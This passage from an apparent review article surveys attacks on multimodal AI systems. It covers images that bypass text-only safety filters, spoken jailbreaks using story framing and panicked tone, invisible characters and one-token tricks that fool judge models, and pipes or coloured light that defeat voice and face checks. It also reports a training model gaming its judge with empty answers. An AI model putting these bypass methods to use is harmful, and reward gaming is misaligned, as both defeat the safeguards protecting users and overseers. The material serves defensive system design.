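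Misreading attacks probably transfer better than jailbreaks because models that describe pictures well must give similar descriptions, but their refusals can have different weaknesses. Nie and colleagues found that the open encoders and two open vision-language models represented pictures in similar ways, and Gupta and colleagues expect attacks to transfer under that condition. Using a closed model therefore gives some protection against image jailbreaks but little against misreading. These attacks were all digital, however, and a picture held up to a kiosk's camera would also have to work despite the effects of the lens, lighting and angle.

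### The same message through different channels

The studies above compare channels that carried different attacks. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) tests the same message in each channel. The researchers gave models videos with questions, picked a wrong answer to each question, and suggested it in the text prompt, in speech added to the soundtrack, or in writing on the screen. These attacks did not require a search for unusual inputs.

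The table shows how often each model chose the suggested wrong answer on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. The "no attack" column shows how often it would have chosen that answer anyway.

| Model | No attack | Prompt text | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18% | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 15% | 37% | 48% | 50% |
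| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10% | 54% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10% | 47% | 32% | 41% |

Prompt text was the most effective channel for attack on two models, and on-screen text was the most effective on the other two. The ranking also changed with the task. On a second benchmark, where models had to name what they saw or heard, prompt text misled Gemini 3.1 Pro less often than on-screen text did, and no channel misled it more than 3% of the time. Speech was never the most effective of the three, but on WorldSense it at least tripled how often every model in the table gave the wrong answer.

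The wording of a misleading hint mattered more than the channel it came through. In a separate test using only speech, a weak hint misled Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 23% of WorldSense questions, while a hint that another language model had written to be persuasive misled it on 82%.

Adding input channels can also make an attack stronger. When asked what a video showed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the answer suggested by misleading speech 24% of the time and the answer suggested by misleading on-screen text 50% of the time. When speech and text suggested the same answer, it gave that answer 83% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the suggested answer less than 2% of the time in all three cases.

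One older model, PandaGPT, hardly reacted to the speech. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition, since a model can't be misled by speech it doesn't understand. Speech input to such a model looks safe in tests, but the protection disappears when the developer improves the model's speech recognition.

These experiments measured wrong answers, not jailbreaks, and the researchers edited the video files directly. The results show how much the same message affects models when it is presented in different forms, but not how well it would work in a noisy restaurant.

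### Filters that read only one channel

Many systems use a separate filter to block harmful requests before they reach the main model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a request moves to a channel the filter doesn't read. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests as plain text, then as pictures of the same words with only a neutral sentence in the text channel. They didn't disguise the requests in either version.

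| Filter | What it reads | Blocked as text | Blocked as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text and images | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The main table in at least one online copy of the paper lists WildGuard's result for text as 0, but the table's caption, the prose and two more detailed tables all give 100.

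The text filters never received the pictures, so they could not have misclassified them. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures, which means their output was the same whatever the picture contained.

Whether an attack then succeeded depended on the main model. Even without a filter, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B refused most of the requests, so attacks succeeded only 3% to 8% of the time in either channel. These refusals could make a defective filter look effective. With a text filter in place, InternVL3's answers to the pictures contained 91 refusals, none of which came from the filter.

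Pixtral-12B refused less often. Without a filter, it complied with 45% of the requests when they were sent as text and 60% when they were sent as pictures. WildGuard reduced compliance to zero for text but only to 59% for pictures. The filter that could read images reduced compliance to 2% for pictures. It also blocked some harmless requests sent as pictures, including 11% of ordinary ones and 81% of those chosen because they sound dangerous. It was about as strict with text.

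Text filters can fail on text too. When Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests as code or formal logic, the filter WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30 of every 100. It blocked 98 of every 100 when the evaluators gave it the original requests, which no filter in real use would receive. A published safety score can therefore depend heavily on which version of a request the evaluators give the filter.

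The kiosk therefore needs a filter for every input channel that reaches the model. If the restaurant adds a camera so that customers can show vouchers, a filter that checks only the transcript of their speech will miss anything written on the voucher. An overall refusal rate won't show this gap, so the designer needs separate results for each channel, and for the filter and the model.

### How narrow is text?

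A typical keyboard has about a hundred keys, but a text box may accept far more characters than that. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes more than 150,000. Some of them are invisible. Persian writers use one to stop neighbouring letters from joining, and others control the direction of text that mixes Arabic and English.

If an application passes invisible characters on, the tokenizer converts them into tokens, so the model receives text that people can't see on the screen. This matters most when people check material from third parties. An employee who approves customer reviews before the kiosk's model reads them may approve text they never saw. A designer can prevent this by accepting only characters on a fixed list, but the list has to include the invisible ones that some languages need.

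Visible characters can also mislead a model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that grade or moderate text, describes how inserting separators into words makes a tokenizer split those words differently. A person can still recognise the words, but the model becomes worse at recognising harmful content.

A single token can fool a model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judge models, which compare an answer with a reference solution and reply yes or no. Developers use these judges to reward other models during training. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model in training had started giving very short answers that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

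They then tested ten empty answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the blank space as correct 77% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 50% and GPT-4o 9%, while o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted it. But on a second set of questions, o1 accepted one of the stock phrases 11% of the time.

Limiting the length of answers would not have helped, because the shortest possible answers were among those that worked. Retraining did help. Zhao and colleagues trained two judges on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and both then rejected nearly all ten answers. The larger judge still accepted a punctuation mark 5% of the time on the second set.

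*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search for more answers that work like these ten, using tokens to which the judge itself assigns a high probability of coming next. The search covered six open judges and several sets of questions, and in 22 of the 24 combinations it found short sequences that produced false acceptance rates above 90%. The list of ten had reached 54% to 72%.

At least single tokens are few enough for a developer to test them all.

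### Filters for unreadable text

Because automated searches often produce gibberish, some defenders try to block text that doesn't look like normal writing. They usually measure this with perplexity, which a language model calculates from the probability p it gives to each of a text's n tokens, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low because each word makes some later words more likely. According to *AdvJudge-Zero*, attack strings from automated searches score between a million and a hundred million. A filter that blocks text scoring above a few thousand would stop them without blocking much normal writing.

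But perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not what the user is asking for. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of harmful requests with that of harmless requests written in the same style.

| Style | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57 | 74 |
| Hypothetical scenario | 23 | 26 |
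| Informal spelling, mixed with Hindi | 420 | 440 |

The harmful requests were slightly more predictable in every style, so no threshold could separate them from the harmless ones. A threshold of 200 would block the informal spelling, but it would also block people who normally write that way. Aswal and Jaiswal chose this spelling because it is common in text messages and online.

The informal spelling also got past other protections. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 61% of the harmful requests in plain English but only 7% of those in the informal spelling. The share of attempts that produced a harmful answer rose from 10% to 50% on GPT-4o mini and from 6% to 63% on Llama 3 8B. Nearly all the answers were relevant to the original request, so the models had interpreted the spelling correctly. Mistral 7B complied 68% of the time with either spelling. These are small models from 2024,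 and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

A readability filter can still be useful because, like the speech-only kiosk, it blocks the strings that attackers can most easily find automatically. With either restriction, attackers can still use any sentence that an ordinary customer might write or say.

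## Does having to speak limit an attacker?

A kiosk that accepts only speech still lets customers say any sentence they like, and their voices carry information that typed text doesn't. How much a microphone limits an attacker depends on which parts of the sound reach the language model.

### Words, delivery and waveform

Speech has three layers. The words are what an accurate transcript would contain. The delivery is how the speaker says them, including tone, pace, pitch, accent and emotion. The waveform is the series of measurements that the microphone records. Two recordings can sound the same to a listener even though their waveforms differ at nearly every measurement.

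An unaided speaker can choose any words and control much of the delivery. Most people can whisper, hurry or sound angry, but few can pass for someone fifty years older or speak ten languages. Speakers can change the waveform only in broad ways, such as by getting louder. Speaking through a tube changes it a little more, but nobody can set the waveform's individual measurements by mouth. An attacker with a phone can prepare a waveform on a computer and play it, although the loudspeaker and the room will distort it.

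| Layer | Can an unaided speaker control it? | Does it reach the language model in a transcribe-first system? | Does it reach an audio language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | Yes, apart from transcription errors | Yes |
| Delivery | Largely | Only if it changes the transcript | Yes, as far as the encoder preserves it |
| Waveform | Only roughly | Only if it changes the transcript | Yes, as far as the encoder preserves it |

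A speech waveform carries thousands of times as many bits as the words alone, so an attacker can vary far more in the input to an audio language model. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the model responds to the extra bits.

### When plain words are enough

In August 2025, the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* described a customer who seemed to crash the chain's ordering system with one absurd order. According to Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025), he wanted to force a human to take over from the AI. He needed no special sound or tone of voice. A customer can speak such an order to any speech system that understands large numbers, or type it on a keyboard. A cap on quantities would have stopped it either way.

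The BBC also described failures that involved no attacker. In one video, the AI kept asking a man who had ordered a large Mountain Dew what he would like to drink. McDonald's withdrew AI from its drive-throughs in 2024 after errors such as adding bacon to a customer's ice cream. Taco Bell said its system had successfully processed two million orders, but its technology chief, Dane Mathews, said the company would think carefully about where to use it. Taco Bell has since added the technology to hundreds more restaurants, as Revell reported, so it evidently considered the problems manageable.

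The customer who ordered the water exploited a missing limit. Jailbreaking a model should be harder. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech can do it. They gave 100 harmful requests to ten open audio language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The models received only synthesised speech, and another language model judged whether each answer complied.

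The researchers separately varied the words, the delivery, and the waveform. A language model rewrote the requests as typical text jailbreaks, as fictional role-play (narrative framing), or as one item among harmless tasks. To vary the delivery, the researchers made 20 recordings of each request that differed in accent, emotion, pace, and the apparent age and sex of the speaker. To vary the waveform, they made 20 versions of each recording with ordinary audio processing, such as added noise or echo. An attack with 20 recordings counted as successful on a request if any one of them worked.

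| Attack | Layer changed | Requests that succeeded | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Typical text jailbreak, spoken | Words | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| Narrative framing | Words | 37.6% | 11.9 |
| Request among harmless tasks | Words | 16.5% | 11.2 |
| Best of 20 deliveries | Delivery, and often language | 45.8% | 74.8 |
| Best of 20 processed versions | Waveform | 22.3% | 58.5 |

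Narrative framing needs only words, and it made models comply with harmful requests about five times as often as plain requests did. The spoken versions averaged 58 words and 25 seconds, so a customer could read one aloud at a kiosk. The times in the table include preparing the audio, getting the model's answer and judging it. They depend on the researchers' computers, but they show that an attacker who varies the delivery needs about six times as long to get the higher success rate.

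### What twenty tries can and cannot show

The recordings behind the 45.8% figure varied in language as well as delivery. Feng and colleagues used machine translation to put many of the requests into nine other languages, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. Translation changes the words, so the figure overstates what an English speaker could achieve by changing only their delivery.

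The other complication is the number of tries. If each of 20 tries had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 46% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46

A plain request succeeded 7.1% of the time on a single try. The result therefore shows only that an attacker who kept trying variations often found one that worked, not that the average change of delivery worked better than speaking normally. Repeating the same recording would not have helped, because the researchers set the models to always give the same answer to the same input.

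A person could try a similar search by voice. The recordings averaged about seven seconds, so saying a request in 20 ways would take more than two minutes, not counting the answers. A queue of impatient drivers or an employee listening in might discourage that, but neither would do much to stop someone using a voice assistant at home.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table gives results for five of the ten, without any defence.

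| Model | Plain request | Narrative framing | Best of 20 deliveries | Best of 20 processed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 19% | 86% | 66% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 20% | 53% | 13% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 55% | 62% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 9% | 12% | 6% |

Varied delivery was the most effective attack on six of the ten models, narrative framing on three, and signal processing on one. A designer can't tell from the average which layer of speech is a particular model's main weakness. MOSS-Audio-4B looks the safest of the five, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests, which would make it a poor assistant.

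### Two defences and what they cost

Feng and colleagues tested two defences. The first, VoiceShield, is a separate filter that checks the audio of each request and blocks it if it sounds malicious. The second is an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer the rest.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical text jailbreak, spoken | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
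| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 deliveries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 processed versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The VoiceShield filter stopped nearly all the text jailbreaks read aloud but hardly affected the search through 20 deliveries. Feng and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't cover enough ways of speaking. Most of the recordings in that search were not in English, so the filter may also be weaker in other languages.

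On average, the instruction worked against every attack, but it made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Some of these requests involve sensitive subjects such as drugs or fraud, so a kiosk that only takes food orders would probably refuse fewer. The instruction also made some attacks more successful. The success rate of the 20 deliveries on MOSS-Audio-4B rose from 12% to 22%, and that of requests hidden among harmless tasks on Voxtral-Small rose from 39% to 50%. None of the attacks adapted to either defence, so the results may overstate how well the defences would work against an attacker who knew about them.

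### Does tone alone get past a refusal?

Two other studies from 2026 kept the words fixed and changed the tone, and their results seem to conflict. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, mainly studied harmful requests wrapped in fictional stories. As a check, they removed the stories and used a speech synthesiser to read the requests in different tones. They write that the success rate stayed below 10% on every model they evaluated, although their table for this test lists only GPT-4o. GPT-4o complied with 5% of the requests as text and 6% as speech, whether the voice was plain or authoritative.

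In a separate test, Yu and colleagues compared a neutral voice with an urgent one. The attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about two and four more successes out of 300 requests. Yu and colleagues call this evidence that delivery alone can work as an attack, but such small increases better support the conclusion in their appendix, drawn from the GPT-4o test, that tone alone is not enough.

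Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, found a much larger effect on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024. They synthesised each of 100 harmful requests in six deliveries, with identical words and equal loudness. They then dropped five requests, three of them because a transcript did not match the intended words. Each row except the last shows how many requests succeeded with one try each.

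| Delivery | Successes out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding, in a different voice | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |
| Any of the six | 44 |

The commanding delivery used a male voice and the others a female one, so the change of speaker may explain part of its success. Even without the commanding delivery, 40 requests succeeded in at least one delivery. Panicked speech worked on 38 requests and the other deliveries added only six more, so they mostly worked on the same requests.

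Qian and Li also tested emotional wording. Emotional words in a flat voice succeeded on 11 of 95 requests, compared with 38 for neutral words in a panicked voice. Their own comparison uses a higher figure of 44 for neutral words with emotional delivery, which matches the number of requests on which at least one of six tries succeeded. The 38 is a fairer basis for comparison because the 44 may give emotional speech more tries than neutral speech.

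Qian and Li suggest that panicked speech may help because emotional speech is rare in safety training, or because the model treats distress as a sign of an emergency. The attack worked on 10 of 15 requests about self-harm and 4 of 14 for hate speech, which fits the emergency explanation, though the groups are small. Fast speech and whispering don't necessarily sound distressed, so their success fits the training explanation better. Qian and Li also found that emotional speech moved the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with refusing, but they treat that result as exploratory.

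### How far the two studies really disagree

Both studies tested two of the same closed models, but they counted successes differently. Yu and colleagues tried each delivery once, while Qian and Li counted a request as a success if any of six deliveries worked.

| Model | Study | Neutral speech, one try | Other deliveries | How successes were counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yu and colleagues | 6% | 6% | One authoritative try |
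| GPT-4o | Qian and Li | 2.1% | 15 of 95 (15.8%) | Any of six deliveries |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yu and colleagues | 4.3% | 5.6% | One urgent try |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qian and Li | at most 3.4% | 21.2% | Any of six deliveries |

Six tries would increase success even if tone had no effect. If each try independently had a 2.1% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 12% of the time, and with a 3.4% chance, 19% of the time. These rates are close to the 15.8% and 21.2% that Qian and Li report. Tone may still have contributed, because real tries are not fully independent. A model that firmly refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. A fair comparison would also give neutral speech six tries.

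The counting rule can't explain the result on Qwen2-Audio, where panicked speech succeeded on 38 requests and neutral speech on 4, with one try per request in each voice. Yu and colleagues did not test that model. They also used different requests, a different speech synthesiser and a different judge, and their urgent voice may have sounded less extreme than the panicked one.

Together, the two studies suggest that tone alone greatly weakened one open model and had little or no demonstrated effect on the two closed ones. All three models date from 2024. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni, a later model from the developer of Qwen2-Audio. It refused every plain request, but for 24% of the requests, at least one of 20 deliveries worked. Since those recordings also changed the language, tone may account for only part of the increase.

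Tone can also strengthen an attack whose wording already works. The next table shows how often Yu and colleagues succeeded when they wrapped one set of 520 requests in stories. The last column gives the most effective of five speaking styles for each model.

| Model | As text | Neutral speech | Most effective style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 84% | 89% |
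| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 56% or 80% | 85% |

Most of the attack's success came from the story, and the voice added to it. A better speaking style added 10 and 5 percentage points on the closed models. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the gain could be about 4 or about 28 points, because two tables in the paper give different figures for neutral speech.

The paper's highest success rate for a spoken attack was 98% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a method that rewrote each request over 30 rounds. The same attack reached 90% with an ordinary synthetic voice.

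### What happens with human voices

Nearly all these results come from synthetic speech. A synthesiser can repeat the same panicked delivery a hundred times, while a person may sound unconvincing, mispronounce words or lose their voice. Synthetic speech may also contain artefacts that affect a model in ways a human voice would not.

Qian and Li asked three people to record the same 20 prompts. The attack succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings (42%) when the speakers were coached to sound panicked, and in 19 of 60 (32%) when they used a commanding voice. These rates are close to the 40% and 31% that synthetic voices achieved on Qwen2-Audio. But Qian and Li don't report a success rate for the same people speaking neutrally, so the test can't show how much of the success came from the delivery. Because there were only 20 distinct prompts, the 60 recordings also provide less evidence than 60 different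 requests would.

Yu and colleagues compared 20 requests embedded in stories and delivered as text, in a plain human voice and in an authoritative human voice. On GPT-4o, the text succeeded 10 times, the plain voice 9 times and the authoritative voice 11 times. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the numbers were 12, 12 and 14. Differences of one or two requests could easily be chance. The test shows that people can deliver the story attack by voice about as successfully as in writing.

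The people in both tests followed the researchers' prompts and coaching. An attacker could likewise plan the words and delivery in advance and rehearse them.

Qian and Li also played some recordings from a smartphone a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. This still produced harmful answers, but less often than feeding the files in directly. They give no counts for this test, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

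### Does transcribing first remove the extra risk?

In a transcribe-first system, the language model receives the same text whether a customer whispers, shouts or pleads, provided that the transcript is accurate. Qian and Li found that Qwen2-Audio complied with 4 of 95 requests given as text, the same number as for neutral speech. With the same language model, accurate transcription should therefore cut the number of successful requests in panicked speech from 38 to roughly 4.

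Transcribing speech first can remove the extra risk from how words are spoken, but it doesn't stop attacks that depend only on the words. Emotional words would remain in the transcript, and so would the stories that Yu and colleagues used. As text, those stories succeeded on 44% of requests to GPT-4o Realtime and 86% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Transcribing speech first could even make attacks easier on a model that handles sound badly. The stories worked on Qwen2.5-Omni more often as text than as speech. Yu and colleagues found that the model refused in only 13% of the failed spoken attempts. In the rest, it broke off early, repeated itself or did both. An accurate transcript would give such a model the attack in a form it can process better. Improving a model's speech recognition can likewise make it easier to mislead.

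The transcription program is also vulnerable. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work on sounds that control Whisper, a widely used transcription program.

### Audio models that behave as if they transcribed first

Some audio language models might ignore tone, in which case transcribing first would change little. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared models that take sound directly with transcribe-first systems built on the same or nearly the same language model. Matching the language models matters because two different ones could disagree for reasons unrelated to sound.

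Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the systems agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the agreement between two audio language models and their transcribe-first counterparts.

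| Task | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox behaved much like its transcribe-first counterpart when the words alone were enough to answer. When both misjudged the topic of a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its counterpart, especially on sarcasm, but it was barely better than chance at detecting sarcasm, so it was not necessarily making good use of tone.

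Billa could also recover loudness and, to a lesser extent, pitch from both models' internal numbers in the final layers. When Billa erased the information that predicted the text, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Erasing pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 3 percentage points on emotion and 4 on sarcasm. It lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on emotion by 18 points, but erasing random information lowered it by 24, so the drop is weak evidence that the model relies on tone.

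These results don't establish that models which behave less like transcribe-first systems are more vulnerable to attacks in a panicked or urgent voice. Qwen2-Audio behaves least like a transcribe-first system in Billa's tests of opinion and sarcasm, and panicked speech affected it strongly in the attack studies. But it is only one model, and Billa tested ordinary tasks, not attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected sarcasm better than the transcribe-first systems, yet Yu and colleagues found that an urgent voice had little effect on it. A model may use tone to understand a speaker without tone affecting its refusals.

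High agreement on ordinary speech is therefore weaker protection than a real transcription step. An attacker looks for the rare recordings on which the two systems differ, and average agreement on ordinary recordings is a poor guide to those. The agreement also may not last. Billa recommends training models to make more use of tone so that they understand speakers better, but this training could also make delivery more useful to attackers.

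Transcribing speech first has few drawbacks for a kiosk. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, the stronger Whisper-based system lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that need only the words. The audio language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks, opinions and commonsense questions. Transcription does remove tone, which could help the system notice that a customer is joking. If a joke might cost the restaurant money, the kiosk can read the order back and ask the customer to confirm it.

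## Can a person without special equipment fool a model?

In experiments, people have fooled models using marker pens, a coloured lamp, plastic pipes and moves in games of Go. Their hands and voices were precise enough to produce adversarial examples, even though people draw crooked lines and never say a sentence the same way twice. However, a computer had usually worked out beforehand what they should do.

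An attacker has to find an input that works and then deliver it to the model. Clumsiness makes delivery harder, but it doesn't affect a search that someone has already run on a computer.

### Lines drawn with a marker

In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues tested whether a few straight black lines could make an image classifier name the wrong object. They used a small YOLOv8 classifier and 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object. A program with white-box access chose where to put the lines and added them to the image files. One line changed the predicted class for 15.2% of the photographs, four lines for 54.8%, and nine lines for 81.8%.

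The program placed those lines exactly, which no person can do, so the researchers gave four people printed photographs and a black marker and asked them to copy the program's lines by eye. For half of the prints, the program had searched for lines that would still work if they were slightly out of place or had gaps in the ink.

Printing and scanning alone changed the predicted class of about a third of the unmarked photographs. The researchers excluded those photographs and any on which the program's own lines had failed. On the rest, hand-drawn copies changed the predicted class 46.2% of the time with ordinary lines and 77.8% of the time with error-tolerant ones. These percentages fit counts of 18 out of 39 and 21 out of 27. With samples that small, the true rates could be quite different, but participants often copied the lines precisely enough to change the prediction.

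Adding lines strengthened the attack on the computer but weakened it when people drew the lines on paper. All the copies with three to seven error-tolerant lines fooled the model, but only 68% of those with eight to twelve did. Khachaturov and colleagues think people struggle to reproduce so many lines accurately.

All these figures are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. Any of the 999 wrong classes will do for someone who only wants to avoid recognition, but a shopper who wants a self-checkout camera to mistake steak for onions needs a specific one. Khachaturov and colleagues found that such targeted attacks worked poorly both on the computer and by hand, because a few black lines give the attacker too few options and small errors change the answer. Even when a participant's copy fooled the classifier, the wrong answer often differed from the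 one the program's version produced. Only 7.7% of the ordinary copies and 25.9% of the error-tolerant ones led to the same wrong class.

The researchers also had four students stick tape around a real paper cup, without touching the cup, using a printed picture as a guide. The classifier, which had labeled the cup a beer glass, misclassified all four versions, for example as a bucket or a paintbrush. The test used one cup in a controlled setting, but the taping worked even though it was visibly inaccurate.

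Hand-drawn lines carry very little information. If a person can place each end of a line to within a twentieth of the picture's width and height, each end has 400 distinguishable positions and the whole line has about 80,000, or 16 bits. Four lines carry about 60 bits, compared with 1.2 million for a small colour image. Restricting an attacker to so few bits made it hard to choose which mistake the classifier made, but not hard to cause a mistake.

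### Doodles that people can copy

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) used curves instead of straight lines and tested more people. They attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, with 400 pictures each. Twenty people then copied the successful curves freehand, using drawing software on a computer or tablet, so the test included errors from drawing by hand but none from printers, paper or cameras.

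| Classifier | Curves per picture | Successes by computer, out of 400 | Successes that survived copying by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 |

Between 16% and 34% of the successful attacks failed when copied by hand. Finding the curves was harder than copying them, and required full access to the classifier and about half an hour on a graphics processor for each picture. At most 27% of the hand-drawn doodles that fooled one classifier also fooled the other.

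Some doodles followed a pattern that Nara and Matsui could describe in words. For example, ResNet-50 classified a helicopter as an aeroplane when a few small circles were added to the picture. The researchers drew similar circles on other helicopter pictures, without a new calculation, and fooled the classifier again. They show selected examples and give no success rate. Still, people can describe such a pattern to each other and use it without a computer.

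Both studies used small image classifiers, not the vision-language models in current products. In 2026, Nie and colleagues misled current models with altered photographs, but the changes were far too fine to draw by hand.

### A printed face under coloured light

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) aimed to design an attack that an amateur could carry out. Face recognition systems often check that a face is live before identifying it, to stop a thief from using a photograph of the owner. The researchers lit printed photographs with coloured light, photographed them with a phone and gave the resulting images to a research system. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38.

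In ordinary light, the prints passed the check for a live face 7% of the time. Under the chosen colours, and from the best angle and distance, they passed 96% of the time. The overall success rate was 88%, counting only attempts where the system also accepted the image quality and matched the face to the right person.

Anyone can switch on a lamp, but a program had to choose the colour, which took about 24,000 queries to the model per picture on average in simulations. The searches for different pictures often ended in similar colours, and the most effective colour had an overall success rate of 87% when the researchers reused it on a set of photographs. One expert could therefore run the search and tell any number of amateurs which colour to use.

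The researchers couldn't run their search on commercial systems because these limit the number of attempts. Instead, they took 500 photographs with random colours, angles and distances, and tried them on two commercial checks for live faces. The checks accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of the photographs. The low rates may be due to the lack of a search, the awkward angles or the stricter systems. One company's system often rejected photographs taken in coloured light before they reached the check. Another precaution, requiring the area around the face to be visible, exposed the edges of the paper.

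Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who work in industry. Of these, 98% thought visible attacks, such as coloured light or patches, were easier to carry out than changes too faint to see, and 78% thought them more harmful. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform and relied on what they reported, so the survey is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often attacks happen.

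### Speaking through a tube

Suppose the restaurant kiosk recognises loyalty customers by voice and charges their accounts. A thief could play a recording of a customer or synthesise the customer's voice, so the designer adds a liveness check, which looks for traces of a loudspeaker or synthetic speech. In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) point out that such defences assume a live human can't produce a targeted attack. They tested this assumption with plastic pipes from a hardware store.

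A person's vocal folds make a buzzing sound, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of its frequencies and weaken others. Speaking through a pipe filters the sound again in a similar way, depending on the pipe's length and width. This shifts the pitch that software detects, and models that identify speakers are sensitive to pitch. The physics is well understood, so a program can simulate a pipe's effect on a recording and check which speaker the model identifies. The attacker needs the model's scores but doesn't need a recording of the victim.

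Fourteen volunteers read 50 sentences in their normal voices. The program predicted which enrolled person the system would mistake each volunteer for when they spoke through three particular pipes. The volunteers then read the sentences through the real pipes. On average, 61.61% of the predicted impersonations worked, and the averages for individual volunteers ranged from 35% to 78%.

This figure is not the chance of impersonating a particular person. One of the models had 7,205 enrolled speakers, and in simulations a volunteer with a single pipe could pass for an average of 163 of them, or about 2%. On a smaller model with 250 speakers, the average was 117, or 47%. An attacker who would accept any customer's account therefore has many possible targets, but may find that no pipe works for one specific customer.

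For comparison, twelve of the volunteers tried to imitate celebrities without a pipe. They watched videos of each target for 5 to 20 minutes and then had five attempts. They succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts (6.2%). Comparing this with 61.61% exaggerates the benefit of the pipe, because the 61.61% leaves out every case in which the program predicted failure. The 6.2% counts all attempts, although the researchers chose targets that the volunteers could impersonate with a pipe.

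A real system might also be harder to fool. The volunteers spoke in a box lined with sound-absorbing panels, and the models always picked one of the enrolled speakers, however poor the match. Ahmed and colleagues found that the models' confidence was lower for speech through a pipe, so a system that rejected uncertain matches would stop some attacks. People are harder to fool than these models. Listeners in an online study judged 63% of the pipe recordings to be unnatural and mistook the attacker for the victim only 16% of the time. An employee near the kiosk would probably notice something odd, but nobody listens to calls to an automated telephone bank.

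### Can a liveness check catch it?

Ahmed and colleagues tried five liveness detectors on the volunteers' recordings, adjusting each to accept all the normal speech. The table gives the share of pipe recordings that the detectors also accepted as live. The researchers retrained the detectors on pipe recordings, first with the three pipes used in the test and then without them.

| Detector | Before retraining | After retraining, same pipes included | After retraining, other pipes only |
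|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect synthetic speech | 77% | 19% | 22% |
| Trained to detect loudspeakers | 99% | 34% | 68% |
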